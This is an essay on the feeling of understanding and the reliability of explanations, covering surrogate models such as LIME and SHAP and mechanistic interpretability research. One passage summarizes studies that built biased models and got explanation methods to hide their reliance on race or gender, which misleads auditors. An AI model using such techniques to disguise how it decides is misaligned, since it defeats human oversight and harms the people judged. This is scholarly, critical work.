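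Stephen Grimm gives the feeling a limited defence. As de Regt and colleagues summarize his view, people tend to feel that they understand something when it fits the rest of their beliefs. The feeling is therefore "conditionally reliable", meaning that it is better evidence of understanding when those other beliefs are accurate. This explains why a modern doctor's feeling of understanding a fever deserves more trust than the same feeling in a doctor who believed in the four humours. But the feeling can still mislead at the edge of what a field knows, where several incompatible accounts may fit everything its members correctly believe. For example, Gamow's holes fitted what good chemists believed about molecules in 1954.

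Grimm (2015) argues in *Understanding and Transparency* that people can't tell by reflection alone whether they understand. He is replying to the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, who claimed that it is impossible to understand something without understanding that one understands it. Grimm compares understanding to having a map of what depends on what, and being able to anticipate how a change in one place would affect the others. The map must also be accurate, and the person must have got it from a reliable source. Rehearsing the changes in her head shows that she can use the map, but not that it meets these two conditions.

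### How a zipper works

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil studied the feeling directly in experiments published in 2002. They taught people to rate their own knowledge on a seven-point scale, then asked how well they understood a long list of devices, such as zippers, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The participants next explained some of these devices step by step and rated their original understanding again. They rated it once more after answering a question that experts considered central, and again after reading an expert's explanation.

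The ratings fell sharply as people went through these steps, and many participants were surprised at how little they knew. Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It was much weaker for facts, procedures and stories, where people judged their knowledge fairly accurately. So the illusion isn't just a general tendency to overestimate one's knowledge. This finding supplies part of what Ylikoski found missing from Trout's evidence.

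Keil suggests four causes:

- People mistake what they could work out by looking at the device for what they already know.
- They understand what a part does, for example that brakes stop a car, and assume that they also know how it does it.
- An explanation has no obvious end, so it is hard to check whether one has a complete one.
- People seldom have to explain anything, and so they seldom find out that they can't.

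The first two mistakes are easy to make with a toy model because all its parts are visible. A reader who has followed them may not notice that she has learned nothing about the target's parts.

Asking people to explain something exposes gaps in their understanding better than it exposes errors. Someone with a complete but false account of how a lock works could write it out fluently, and would have no reason to lower her rating of her own understanding until she read the expert's explanation. Gamow could likewise have explained his diamond model of the genetic code at length, although it was wrong.

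### Detail that does no work

People can also feel that they understand more because an explanation includes details that have nothing to do with it. In 2008 Deena Weisberg, Keil and colleagues gave 81 people without training in neuroscience short explanations of findings in psychology. Some explanations were good and some merely restated the finding. Half of them also mentioned the brain, in words that added nothing to the reasoning. Participants rated how satisfying they found each one, from −3 to +3:

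| | Without neuroscience | With irrelevant neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good explanation | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Bad explanation | −0.73 | 0.16 |

The brain made almost no difference to the good explanations, but it moved the bad ones from unsatisfying to slightly satisfying.

Emily Hopkins, Weisberg and Jordan Taylor showed in 2016 that this isn't limited to explanations about brains. They took findings from six fields, from physics to social science, and wrote two kinds of explanation for them. One kind stayed within the field, and the other added irrelevant information from the next more basic field, such as chemistry in a biological explanation. People preferred the versions with the added information. They seem to like hearing about smaller parts and more basic processes, whether or not these are relevant to the question.

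This is awkward for anyone who judges mechanistic explanations by how satisfying they are, because such explanations work by describing smaller parts. But the participants judged whether explanations were satisfying, not whether they were true, so the experiments don't show how many people believed the bad ones.

### When people credit others with understanding

Philosophers who argue about whether understanding requires truth often appeal to what people would ordinarily say, which psychologists can test. Daniel Wilkenfeld, Dillon Plunkett and Tania Lombrozo found that people require a deeper explanation to say that someone "understands" why something happens than to say that she "knows" why. People were also more willing to defer to someone as an expert when they said that she "understands."

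A 2012 experiment by Mike Braverman, Jonathan Waskan and colleagues comes closer to the question about falsehood, although it concerned the word "explanation". People with extensive scientific training required that an explanation could make an event intelligible, but it was less clear that they required it to be accurate. This agrees with how Machamer, Darden and Craver used the word in 2000, when they called the holes in DNA an explanation.

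Such results can refute a philosopher's claim that nobody would call a false account an explanation, but they can't show that a false account lets anyone predict or control anything. Judgements about who understands also depend on what the judges believe.

### Ylikoski's test

Ylikoski proposes judging people's understanding by what they can do, regardless of how they feel or what they picture in their heads. He thinks that to understand something is to know what depends on what. People show this knowledge by controlling the thing, predicting what it will do, and explaining it. Explaining it means answering Woodward's "what if" questions. The more of these questions a person can answer correctly, and the more varied they are, the better she understands.

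The answers have to be right about the phenomenon, not just the theory. Ylikoski warns that scientists can confuse understanding the theory with understanding the phenomenon, especially when the theory was hard to learn.

A popular account of why aeroplanes fly can make people feel that they understand flight when they don't. According to this account, a wing is more curved on top, so air going over it has farther to travel than air going underneath. Both streams must reach the back of the wing at the same time, so the upper one moves faster. By Bernoulli's principle, faster air has lower pressure, and the higher pressure below pushes the wing up.

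This is easy to follow and to calculate with. Take a light aircraft of 1,100 kilograms with 16 square metres of wing, flying at 60 metres per second, and suppose that the path over the top is 2% longer. The upper air then moves at 61.2 metres per second. With an air density of 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre, the difference in pressure is

½ × 1.2 × (61.2² − 60²) ≈ 87 pascals,

which gives a lift of about 1,400 newtons over the whole wing. That would hold up about 140 kilograms, an eighth of the aircraft.

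The mistake is the claim that the two streams must arrive together. In wind tunnels, the upper stream reaches the back of the wing first. The air above does move faster and have lower pressure, but the difference is much larger than the account predicts, and it depends heavily on the angle at which the wing meets the air.

| Change | Equal-time account | Real wing |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft flies twice as fast at the same angle | Four times the lift | Four times the lift |
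| The pilot raises the nose slightly | The same lift | More lift |
| The wing has the same shape above and below | No lift | Lift, if the wing meets the air at an angle |
| The aircraft flies upside down | The air pushes it down | It can stay up if the pilot tilts the wing enough |

A student could give every answer in the middle column without hesitating. She would pass de Regt and Dieks's test for finding a theory intelligible, but would be wrong about real wings in three cases out of four. She could not tell from how the account feels to her which answer is right. By Ylikoski's first two measures, a pilot who has never heard of Bernoulli but knows what happens when the nose goes up understands wings better than she does.

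Ylikoski's test doesn't directly require a true mechanism, as the correct answer about speed shows. A wrong mechanism becomes easier to catch when the questions concern its parts, such as whether two puffs of smoke that separate at the front of the wing will meet again at the back. Ylikoski also suggests writing an explanation out as a deductive argument to expose hidden assumptions. In this case, the claim that both streams arrive together would have to appear as a premise, and somebody might then ask why it should be true. He admits that the method does little against filler terms, because an argument can be valid even when its terms are vague.

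### Clear models and missed mistakes

Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the same gap between a model and its target in experiments with 3,800 people, published in 2021. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a simple formula. For some participants the formula used two facts about each flat, its floor area and number of bathrooms, and for others it used eight. Some could see how the formula weighted these facts, while others saw only its predictions.

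People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing its predictions, so they understood the model, but they were no more inclined than the others to follow its advice. The researchers also included a few unusual flats that the formula priced badly, such as a small one with three bathrooms. People who could see the formula were worse at correcting these mistakes than people who couldn't. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded those who saw it. In a later experiment, the researchers pointed out which flats were unusual, and seeing the formula no longer put people at a disadvantage.

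In 2025 Mark Steyvers and colleagues asked people to estimate how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. People who read the model's usual explanations overestimated its accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Their estimates became more accurate when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's confidence in each answer.

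## Simple stand-ins for opaque learned models

The people who priced New York flats could at least read the formula, but nobody can read a large *neural network* that way. It is a mathematical function made of many simple connected units. A training program adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the network makes a mistake on its training data, so the developers don't write the network's rules themselves. They know how every unit works but may not know why the network turned down a particular loan. One common response is to build a much simpler model that imitates the network, called a *surrogate model*, and offer it as the explanation.

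### How to build a surrogate

To explain a loan network, a developer can ignore its insides and work only with what goes in and what comes out:

1. She collects descriptions of applicants, real or invented, and runs the network on each.
2. She fits a simple model to the network's decisions, such as a short list of if-then rules, a decision tree or a weighted sum.
3. She shows the simple model to people who want to know how the network decides.

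A *global* surrogate imitates the network for every kind of applicant, while a *local* one does so only for applicants similar to the one who wants an explanation. The best-known local method is LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016. As Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, describes it, LIME makes many altered copies of one applicant, with a different salary or debt, and runs the network on all of them. It then looks for the simple model g that minimizes

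Σ π(x′) [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g),

where f is the network and x′ stands for each copy in turn. The weight π(x′) is larger for copies closer to the real applicant, and Ω(g) is a penalty that grows with the complexity of g. Another popular method, SHAP, solves the same kind of problem with weights taken from game theory.

Suppose a network gives someone who earns x thousand pounds a 1/(1 + e^(−(x−30)/5)) chance of approval. At £30,000 the chance is 50%, and each extra £1,000 near that income adds about 5 percentage points, so a straight line through that point with that slope is a good local surrogate. At £32,000 the line gives 60% and the network 59.9%, but at £50,000 the line gives an impossible 150% and the network 98%. Similarly, the ideal gas law works for a thin gas but fails when the gas is compressed into a small bottle.

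Developers usually judge a surrogate by its *fidelity*, the share of cases in which it gives the same output as the model it imitates. When the outputs are numbers, they use other measures of closeness. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses R², the proportion of the variation in the network's outputs that the surrogate reproduces, and *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) uses the typical size of the error over 50,000 artificial cases. An overall figure can mislead when one outcome is rare. If a network approves 95% of applicants, a surrogate that approves everyone has a fidelity of 95% but matches none of the rejections. Some researchers therefore calculate fidelity separately for each outcome, according to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods.

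### Income and postcode

Even a surrogate that does well on both outcomes can be wrong about what the network uses. Take 1,000 applicants whose income band and postcode group usually go together:

| | Postcode group A | Postcode group B |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 475 | 25 |
| Low income | 25 | 475 |

The network approves everyone with a high income and ignores postcodes. The surrogate approves everyone in group A and ignores income. They agree about 950 applicants, so the surrogate's fidelity is 95%, and it is also 95% for approvals and rejections taken separately. (R² would be 0.80.)

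If we switch every applicant's postcode to the other group and keep incomes the same, the surrogate predicts 1,000 changed decisions, but none of the network's decisions change. The two then agree on only 50 applicants, a fidelity of 5%.

A developer who gave the fitting program both features and all 1,000 applicants would have avoided this mistake, because a rule based on income would have matched every decision. But an outside auditor may know people's addresses and not their incomes. Someone with a small sample can also go wrong. Income and postcode agree for every applicant in more than a third of random samples of 20, and such a sample gives no reason to prefer either rule. LIME reduces the danger by altering features separately, although some of its altered copies may be unlike any real applicant.

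The straight line is false, but it is an idealization because it uses the right input and its user can work out the distance at which it goes wrong. The postcode rule is false because it gives the wrong mechanism, like Gamow's holes. A fidelity score doesn't show whether a developer has an idealization or a wrong mechanism.

### Rudin's case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that surrogate explanations "must be wrong", because a surrogate that matched the original model perfectly would make the original unnecessary. A surrogate that matches in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a user who can't tell which cases those are has no reason to trust any of the explanations.

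Both steps need some care. A surrogate that is wrong about some cases can still be right about the one being explained, as the straight line is at £32,000. But a surrogate that agrees with the model 90% of the time may give correct explanations less often than that. The postcode rule gives the wrong reason for all 950 applicants whose decisions it gets right.

Rudin knows this and considers it the more important problem. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores. Race mattered in that model even after allowing for age and criminal history, and the reporters accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS doesn't seem to be linear, and that it may be connected with race only because age and criminal history are. She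 can't be sure, since the formula is secret. (ProPublica also found that the tool wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones, and this finding doesn't need the linear model.)

Rudin advises using a model that people can read from the start, at least where a mistake could harm someone's health or take away their freedom. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistyped 1% of them, about 73% of the forms would contain an error. Rudin reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict new arrests as well as COMPAS does. When she helped to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of the methods she compared differed by at most 1%.

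This works best for data in tables with meaningful columns. Rudin accepts that neural networks do much better on images, though she thinks developers can make those networks partly readable. Nobody has found three rules that could replace a large language model. The choice can be hard even in medicine. *Stop comparing spells* describes a hypothetical opaque model that catches 85% of coming cardiac arrests in intensive care, and a readable one with five variables that catches 75%. Out of every 1,000 arrests, the readable model would miss 100 more. The paper first replies that such gaps often come from too little work on readable models. That may be true, but further work wouldn't help a hospital that has to choose today.

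A readable model doesn't always give a good explanation either. Suppose a decision tree first checks whether an applicant is over 40 and then, on both branches, rejects people with low incomes. Anyone who reads off the path to a rejection will mention age, even though it made no difference. *No silver bullet* therefore argues that people who use decision trees still need a program to work out which conditions mattered. But that program can calculate the answer exactly from the tree, which is a large advantage over guessing it from a network's inputs and outputs.

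### Does a surrogate count as an idealization?

Fleisher defends surrogates against the charge that they only rationalize decisions. He concedes that a surrogate calculates something different from the network and sometimes disagrees with it. But the ideal gas law is in the same position with respect to gases, and people learn from it. He thinks that LIME's distortions have three benefits typical of idealizations in science:

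- They make the model simple enough to follow.
- They mark what makes no difference. LIME greys out the parts of a photograph that hardly affected the network's label.
- They direct attention to one pattern among many, in this case the effect of small changes to the applicant.

The postcode rule seems to have all three. It is very simple, it gives income a weight of zero, and it directs attention to a single pattern. Fleisher says that these signs are fallible and that a model must also predict well, but the postcode rule predicts well too. His definition of an explanation excludes it, because he defines an explanation as information about causal patterns, in Woodward's sense of what would change under an intervention. His argument therefore defends surrogates that are right about interventions. He also acknowledges that current methods such as LIME and SHAP often disagree about which features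 mattered, and that successful uses may be rare so far.

When critics ask how anyone could know that a surrogate is right about a network, Fleisher answers that scientists have the same difficulty with bats and the climate, which they also know only through models. I think he could have given a stronger answer, because nobody can rerun the evolution of bats, but an auditor with access to the network can switch 1,000 postcodes and see how its output changes.

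Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees with Fleisher that falsehood by itself is no objection, but she wants to know which methods actually succeed as idealizations. She begins with one that failed. A Dutch model of nitrogen pollution saved computing time by letting nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much farther. It put too much of the blame on farms, and the modellers later dropped the assumption. To separate idealization from deception, Sullivan asks four questions about a method:

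1. What is the explanation for, and does that purpose suit the situation?
2. What kind of idealization is it, and what justifies that kind?
3. Is there a test for whether the method distorts only what it is allowed to distort, and does the method pass?
4. Do the people who receive the explanation realize that it is an idealization, and what it is for?

A method has to pass at every stage, and the answers have to fit together. The third question is the most technical. Sullivan provisionally assumes that these methods aim at Strevens's kind of idealization, which distorts only what makes no difference. She offers three possible rules for testing this. The *map* rule requires the surrogate to give the same output as the network for every input. The *elimination* rule requires the network to reach the same decision after someone removes the features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant. The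 third rule relaxes either of these, requiring it to hold only with some minimum probability.

The postcode rule passes a relaxed map rule with a threshold of 90%. It fails elimination because it treats income as irrelevant. If an auditor replaces each applicant's income with that of another applicant chosen at random, about half of the network's decisions change. Sullivan doesn't discuss the fact that a network can't run with an input missing, so the auditor has to choose a replacement value. If she uses "high income" for everyone, the rule will pass the test for all 500 approved applicants, even though income decided their cases too.

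None of the leading methods clearly meets these standards. LIME and SHAP fail the map rule, because even the best method in the comparison Sullivan cites only came close to 85% agreement, and LIME often scored lower. She knows of no experiment that tests elimination directly, but people have manipulated both methods so easily that she doubts they meet that standard reliably.

She also examines *counterfactual explanations*, which give a small change that would have reversed the decision, such as "you would have got the loan with £2,000 less debt". Many such explanations can be true of the same network, and which one to give depends on the purpose. If the aim is to advise the applicant, it makes sense to mention only what the applicant can change. But if the network rejected the applicant mainly because of race, such advice hides the reason. Sullivan accepts the advice if it is labelled as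 advice. Even then it can fail, because most of these methods ignore how one change in a person's life causes others. She names one probabilistic method, by Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues, as a possible success.

Her evaluation rests on published experiments and on the assumption about Strevens, so a method that fails it might still succeed as another kind of idealization. For instance, engineers could use LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals together, as chemists use incompatible models of the same bond. Someone would then have to decide what to do when the methods conflict.

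### A toy model of a model

Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, compares very simple surrogates with toy models in science and finds an important difference in what they represent. The ideal gas model represents a gas, as a more detailed gas model does, but a surrogate represents another model, which may itself be wrong about the world. Fidelity concerns only how well the surrogate matches that model, not whether the model is right.

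Páez thinks surrogates don't fit the usual categories of idealization. A physicist can hope to correct the distortions in an idealized model, but correcting all of them in a surrogate would reproduce the network it was meant to explain. He also argues that surrogates don't isolate the factors that make a difference, because developers can often find many equally accurate surrogates that use different features, and there is no known "ground truth" for choosing between them.

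The second argument seems mistaken to me. Suppose employment type also agrees with income band in 950 cases. A surrogate based on employment would then have the same fidelity as the postcode rule, but there would still be a fact about what the network uses, and an auditor could discover it by changing one feature at a time. The tie only shows that fidelity isn't enough to determine what the network uses.

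Páez doesn't think that resemblance can explain a surrogate's value, so he looks for the value in what people can do with it. He requires that a toy surrogate approximate the network reasonably well and that user studies confirm that people understand it. Developers often skip the user studies. He cites a survey of 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations, of which only 36 included a study with users.

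Páez's main example comes from Osbert Bastani and colleagues, who extracted a single decision tree from a *random forest*, a model in which many decision trees vote. The forest rated patients' risk of type II diabetes. In a user study, people answered more questions about risky groups correctly with the tree than with a list of rules. Páez thinks that patients could use the tree too, since it shows that lower cholesterol together with less smoking can move a person into the low-risk class. But the forest might not reclassify that person, and whether these changes would make the person less likely to get diabetes is a medical question. Páez admits that surrogates like the tree don't supply that causal medical knowledge.

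He judges understanding by correct answers to "what if" questions, as Ylikoski does, and the postcode rule fails that test badly. Yet he quotes with approval a claim by Bastani's group that a surrogate mirrors the complex model's computation as long as it approximates that model well, and the postcode rule is a counterexample to that claim.

Two of his other examples support Rudin better than they support surrogates. One is a checklist for deciding which defendants to release before trial. It uses only age and previous failures to appear in court, yet did as well as random forests with 64 features. Its makers fitted it to records of past cases, not to another model's outputs, so it could replace an opaque model rather than explain one. The same is true of the other example, a list of rules for predicting strokes.

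In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez proposes calling such systems "understandable" rather than "explainable" AI, arguing that surrogates are always false and explanations should be true. Rudin would call surrogates "summaries of predictions". Her term is safer, because the postcode rule is a good summary of 1,000 decisions, and nobody who heard it called a summary would conclude that moving house gets people loans.

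### Surrogates that hid race and gender

If the network had decided by postcode, a surrogate based on income would also have had 95% fidelity, and it would have made the network's decisions look acceptable. In a city where postcode is closely tied to race, that would be worse than the original mistake.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, pointed out that an explanation can closely match a model's predictions without reflecting its biases, and they used such explanations to mislead domain experts into trusting a model they should have distrusted. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that decided by race or gender alone and got LIME and SHAP to produce innocent-looking explanations for them, though the bias was hidden less completely from SHAP. Both studies involved deliberate deception and the explanation methods of that time, so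 they don't show how often explanations mislead by accident.

Newer surrogates fit more closely, but the criterion for success has not necessarily changed. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* still takes high fidelity to indicate a "trustworthy representation" of the network's local behaviour. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* replaces the straight line with more flexible shapes but measures local fidelity by how closely the outputs match. A more flexible surrogate can follow a curve that a straight line misses, but its score won't reveal that it relies on the wrong input if that input varies with the right one in the cases used for scoring.

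The most direct recent evidence about fidelity comes from *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025), which fitted linear surrogates to networks that predict numbers and measured how much of each network's output the surrogates reproduced. Surrogates with high fidelity often lacked whatever made the network predict better than a simple model. In several cases they predicted worse than a linear model fitted directly to the data. If a surrogate reproduces 95% of the variation in a network's predictions, the missing 5% may include the network's entire advantage over a simple model. So a doctor who wants to learn about a disease, and not just about the network, may do better to fit a simple model to patients' records than to use a surrogate.

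### What a false surrogate is good for

A teacher can use the postcode rule to show what a decision rule is or how a correlation misleads. The rule also correctly predicts the network's decision for 95% of new applicants from the same city. But that figure depends on the city as well as the network. If well-paid people move into group B until income and postcode agree for only 700 applicants in 1,000, the fidelity falls to 70%, although neither model has changed.

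Surrogates are probably most useful as a source of hypotheses. Ribeiro's group trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using photographs chosen so that the wolves stood in snow. When LIME highlighted the snow in the background, they already knew it was right. A developer who didn't know could test the idea by putting a husky on snow and a wolf on grass. The postcode rule could also prompt a useful test, since an auditor who suspects the bank of judging people by their address can switch the postcodes and find that she was wrong.

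Until someone has done such a test, a surrogate is a poor basis for contesting a decision. Fleisher, though sympathetic to these methods, says that telling an applicant her income was too low is a proper justification only if income drove the decision. In the example, the network rejects 500 people, and the postcode rule gives 475 of them a false reason. They might complain about discrimination that didn't occur or pay for a move that won't help.

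The other 25 are low earners in group A, where the postcode rule predicts approval. They may be the most puzzled by their rejection, and the surrogate provides no reason for it, not even a false one. It is also wrong about the 25 high earners in group B. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) advises developers to report the share of cases in which a local surrogate fits acceptably and to flag the regions where a global one is unreliable. A developer who followed this advice would have warned those 50 people but not the other 950, because the surrogate predicts their decisions correctly even though it gives the wrong reason for them.

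## Mechanisms found inside neural networks

An auditor who changes a loan network's inputs can discover that it depends on income, but not how it uses income. *Mechanistic interpretability* tries to find that out by looking for the internal parts and operations that cause a network's behaviour. Unlike Hodgkin and Huxley, its researchers can read the strength of every connection exactly, set any unit to any value and repeat an experiment with identical results. But a list of billions of connection strengths doesn't give anyone an explanation they can follow.

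### What counts as explaining a network

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish two kinds of faithfulness that are easy to confuse. An explanation is *behaviourally faithful* if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is *explanatorily faithful* if its intermediate steps also match the network's *activations*, the values its units take as it computes an output. The postcode rule was only behaviourally faithful, because it reproduced the loan network's decisions but not how the network reached them.

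Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require that an explanation refer to real entities inside the network, give a continuous chain of causes, and make predictions that could turn out false. These conditions are close to Kaplan and Craver's mapping requirement plus Karl Popper's demand for falsifiability.

Two explanations can seem to meet these conditions and still conflict. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, mention two research groups who studied the same kind of network and proposed inconsistent mechanisms for it. To choose between such accounts, they recommend "explanatory virtues", which they take to be signs of truth. They consider three the most important for this purpose:

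- simplicity
- fruitfulness, meaning that the explanation fits data that nobody had when they proposed it
- being *hard to vary*, meaning that no small change would improve the explanation's fit by more than it adds in complexity

Gamow's holes suggest that these virtues don't deserve equal weight. His scheme was simple, and it was hard to vary because it needed both of its assumptions about symmetry to give the right number. But it failed on fruitfulness when biochemists found amino acid sequences that it didn't allow.

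In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) say that the field looks for mechanisms in roughly the sense of Machamer, Darden and Craver. But they question the common assumption that every network has one true set of parts. Biologists can describe a nerve cell as a component that fires, or describe the ion channels that make it fire, and neither description is the only correct one. Williams and colleagues would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

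This seems right for descriptions at different levels. It helps less when two accounts disagree about what the same units do, because at most one of them can be right about what would happen if someone changed those units.

### Storing five features in two dimensions

Researchers often study tiny networks in the hope of learning about large ones. These networks are toy models, and Reutlinger and colleagues would call them autonomous because they are not based on a well-confirmed theory of learning. The best-known example is in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), in which Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic investigated why single units in real networks, called neurons, often respond to several unrelated things.

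In one of their experiments, a network receives five numbers, squeezes them into two and then tries to restore all five. Each number stands for the strength of a *feature*, a property that an input may have, such as being in French. The network computes

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where x is the list of five strengths, W holds one arrow in the plane for each feature, b is a list of constants and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When most features are present most of the time, the trained network keeps the two most important ones, gives them perpendicular arrows and ignores the other three. When features are rare, it stores all five, with their arrows pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Elhage and colleagues call this *superposition*.

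Rarity matters because the network makes errors when some features are present together. Suppose the arrows have length 1 and one feature is present with strength 1. The network reads 1 for that feature, cos 72° = 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the other two. ReLU removes the negative readings, and a constant of −0.31 removes the neighbours' readings, which leaves 0.69 for the right feature and nothing for the rest. But if two features that aren't neighbours are present together, their arrows mostly cancel out, and the network reads back only the feature between them, which was absent. If each feature is present 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more coincide in only about 2% of cases, compared with 81% if each is present half the time.

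The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce superposition, but researchers needed other evidence that large models use it. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and colleagues found that early layers of language models detect phrases such as "social security" through combinations of neurons, each of which also responds to many other phrases. Others used *sparse autoencoders*, extra networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic extracted more than 4,000 features from a layer with 512 neurons. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a large commercial model, using lists of up to 34 million directions. When they fixed the activation along the Golden Gate Bridge direction at ten times its normal maximum, the model's answers identified it as the bridge.

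That last result shows that the direction affects what the model writes. A long list of readable features is weaker evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a review of such failures, reports that sparse autoencoders also find apparently meaningful features in networks with random weights. The length of the list also depends on the experimenters' choices. In a longer list, one feature may split into several narrower ones, and Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a correct number to find. The evidence from large models supports the general idea that they represent more features than they have neurons, but it doesn't show that they arrange those features as neatly as the toy network does.

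### The clock and the pizza

*Modular addition* is how people add hours. On a twelve-hour dial, 9 + 5 = 2, because 14 is 2 more than 12. Neural networks can learn this kind of sum from examples, and researchers have proposed two mechanisms by which they might do it.

Both begin by placing the numbers round a circle, as on a clock face. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers (30° on a twelve-hour dial), the number a is at the point (cos wa, sin wa). The first account, which Neel Nanda and colleagues published in 2023, says that the network then adds the two angles, using

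cos(wa + wb) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

and a similar identity for the sine. For 9 and 5 the angles are 270° and 150°. The cosine of their sum is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the sine comes to 0.87. That is the point at 60°, or 2 o'clock.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this the clock algorithm and proposed that some networks use another, the pizza algorithm, which takes the average of the two points. The average of 9 and 5 lies inside the circle, towards 7 o'clock, because 7 is half of 9 + 5. The average of 1 and 1 is at 1 o'clock. Both pairs add up to 2 on the clock, and every pair that does has its average on the line through 1 and 7. Every other answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the average is closest to, as if choosing a slice of pizza.

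The pizza fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The average of 9 and 3 is the centre of the circle, and so is the average of 8 and 2, although the answers are 12 and 10. All the lines meet at the centre, so the network can't tell which answer is right. The formulas for the score that each algorithm gives to a possible answer c contain the same weakness:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

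The extra factor is 1 when the numbers are equal, 0.5 for 9 and 5, and 0 for 9 and 3. Zhong and colleagues trained their networks on a dial of 59 numbers, which has no exactly opposite pairs, but nearly opposite pairs still get weak scores. The networks make up for this by using several circles that space the numbers differently, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another. One network got 33% of the sums right when Zhong and colleagues left it only one circle, 91% with three circles, and all of them when complete.

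Both algorithms are easy to follow and both lead to correct sums, so checking a network's answers can't decide between them. Zhong and colleagues compared two networks that differed in their *attention*, the part that controls how much each input contributes at each step. One had ordinary attention, which can multiply its inputs. The other had fixed attention, which can only add them. They used two measures, both of which can reach 1:

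| Measure | Clock | Pizza | Ordinary attention | Fixed attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How similarly the scores respond to a small shift in either number's point | Low | High | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| How little the correct answer's score depends on the distance between the numbers | High | Low | 0.85 | 0.17 |

They concluded that the first network used the clock and the second used the pizza. They also reduced the second network to one circle and checked both formulas directly. The pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the network's scores. The clock formula also fit fairly well, accounting for 75%, although this network almost certainly doesn't use the clock.

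Only some of this evidence came from inside the networks. The scores and the mistakes on nearly opposite numbers are outputs, though they are more detailed than a list of answers. Williams and colleagues recommend looking for patterns of failure like these and criticize the habit of treating the study of behaviour as inferior to the study of mechanisms.

### Does any network use the clock?

Two later papers with overlapping authors dispute the idea that networks learn two unrelated algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of one strategy, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem shows how a number can be identified from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided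 by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, but less exactly, each group of neurons narrows down the possible answers, and only the right one is in every group's range. McCracken and colleagues allow that networks may carry out this strategy with very different circuits, so Zhong and colleagues can accept their conclusion as a higher-level description.

The other paper is harder to reconcile with the original result. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, claim that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They studied hundreds of trained networks and two that Zhong and colleagues had published. In each network, they looked at the joint activations of all the neurons that work on one circle. Adding the angles should make these activations form a circle, but they formed a filled disc, as averaging would produce, even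 in the published network that was supposed to be a clock.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also repeated Zhong and colleagues' two measurements and found that neither always separates networks with ordinary attention from those with fixed attention. They describe the remaining difference between the two groups as small, although in their own table they label it "very strong" for the first measure. They also found that ordinary attention does a little of the multiplying that the clock needs. So the two kinds of network probably differ, but by less than the names "clock" and "pizza" suggest. Both papers make claims about the same layer of the same networks, so their disagreement is not about levels of description. If the later paper is right, the clock account is intelligible and passed several tests, but it is wrong about the networks it became famous for describing.

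### Tens of thousands of explanations for six neurons

How many accounts can pass the usual tests? Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, answered this for networks so small that they could check a very large number of candidates. Their first example had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps, for example:

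- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

When both inputs are 1, both bracketed steps are true in the first version and false in the second. The two versions give the same answers but differ in their intermediate steps.

Méloux and colleagues followed two strategies that researchers use on larger networks. In the first, they looked for a *circuit*, a subset of neurons and connections that could compute XOR alone, and then for logical steps its neurons might be carrying out. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each. In the second, they started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched their steps. A place counted as a match only if the network responded exactly as the algorithm predicted whenever they replaced an internal value with the value from another input. They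 found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. In total, more than 45,000 explanations passed, and most were incompatible with one another.

When the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the first strategy rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks, but no network had exactly one circuit interpretation.

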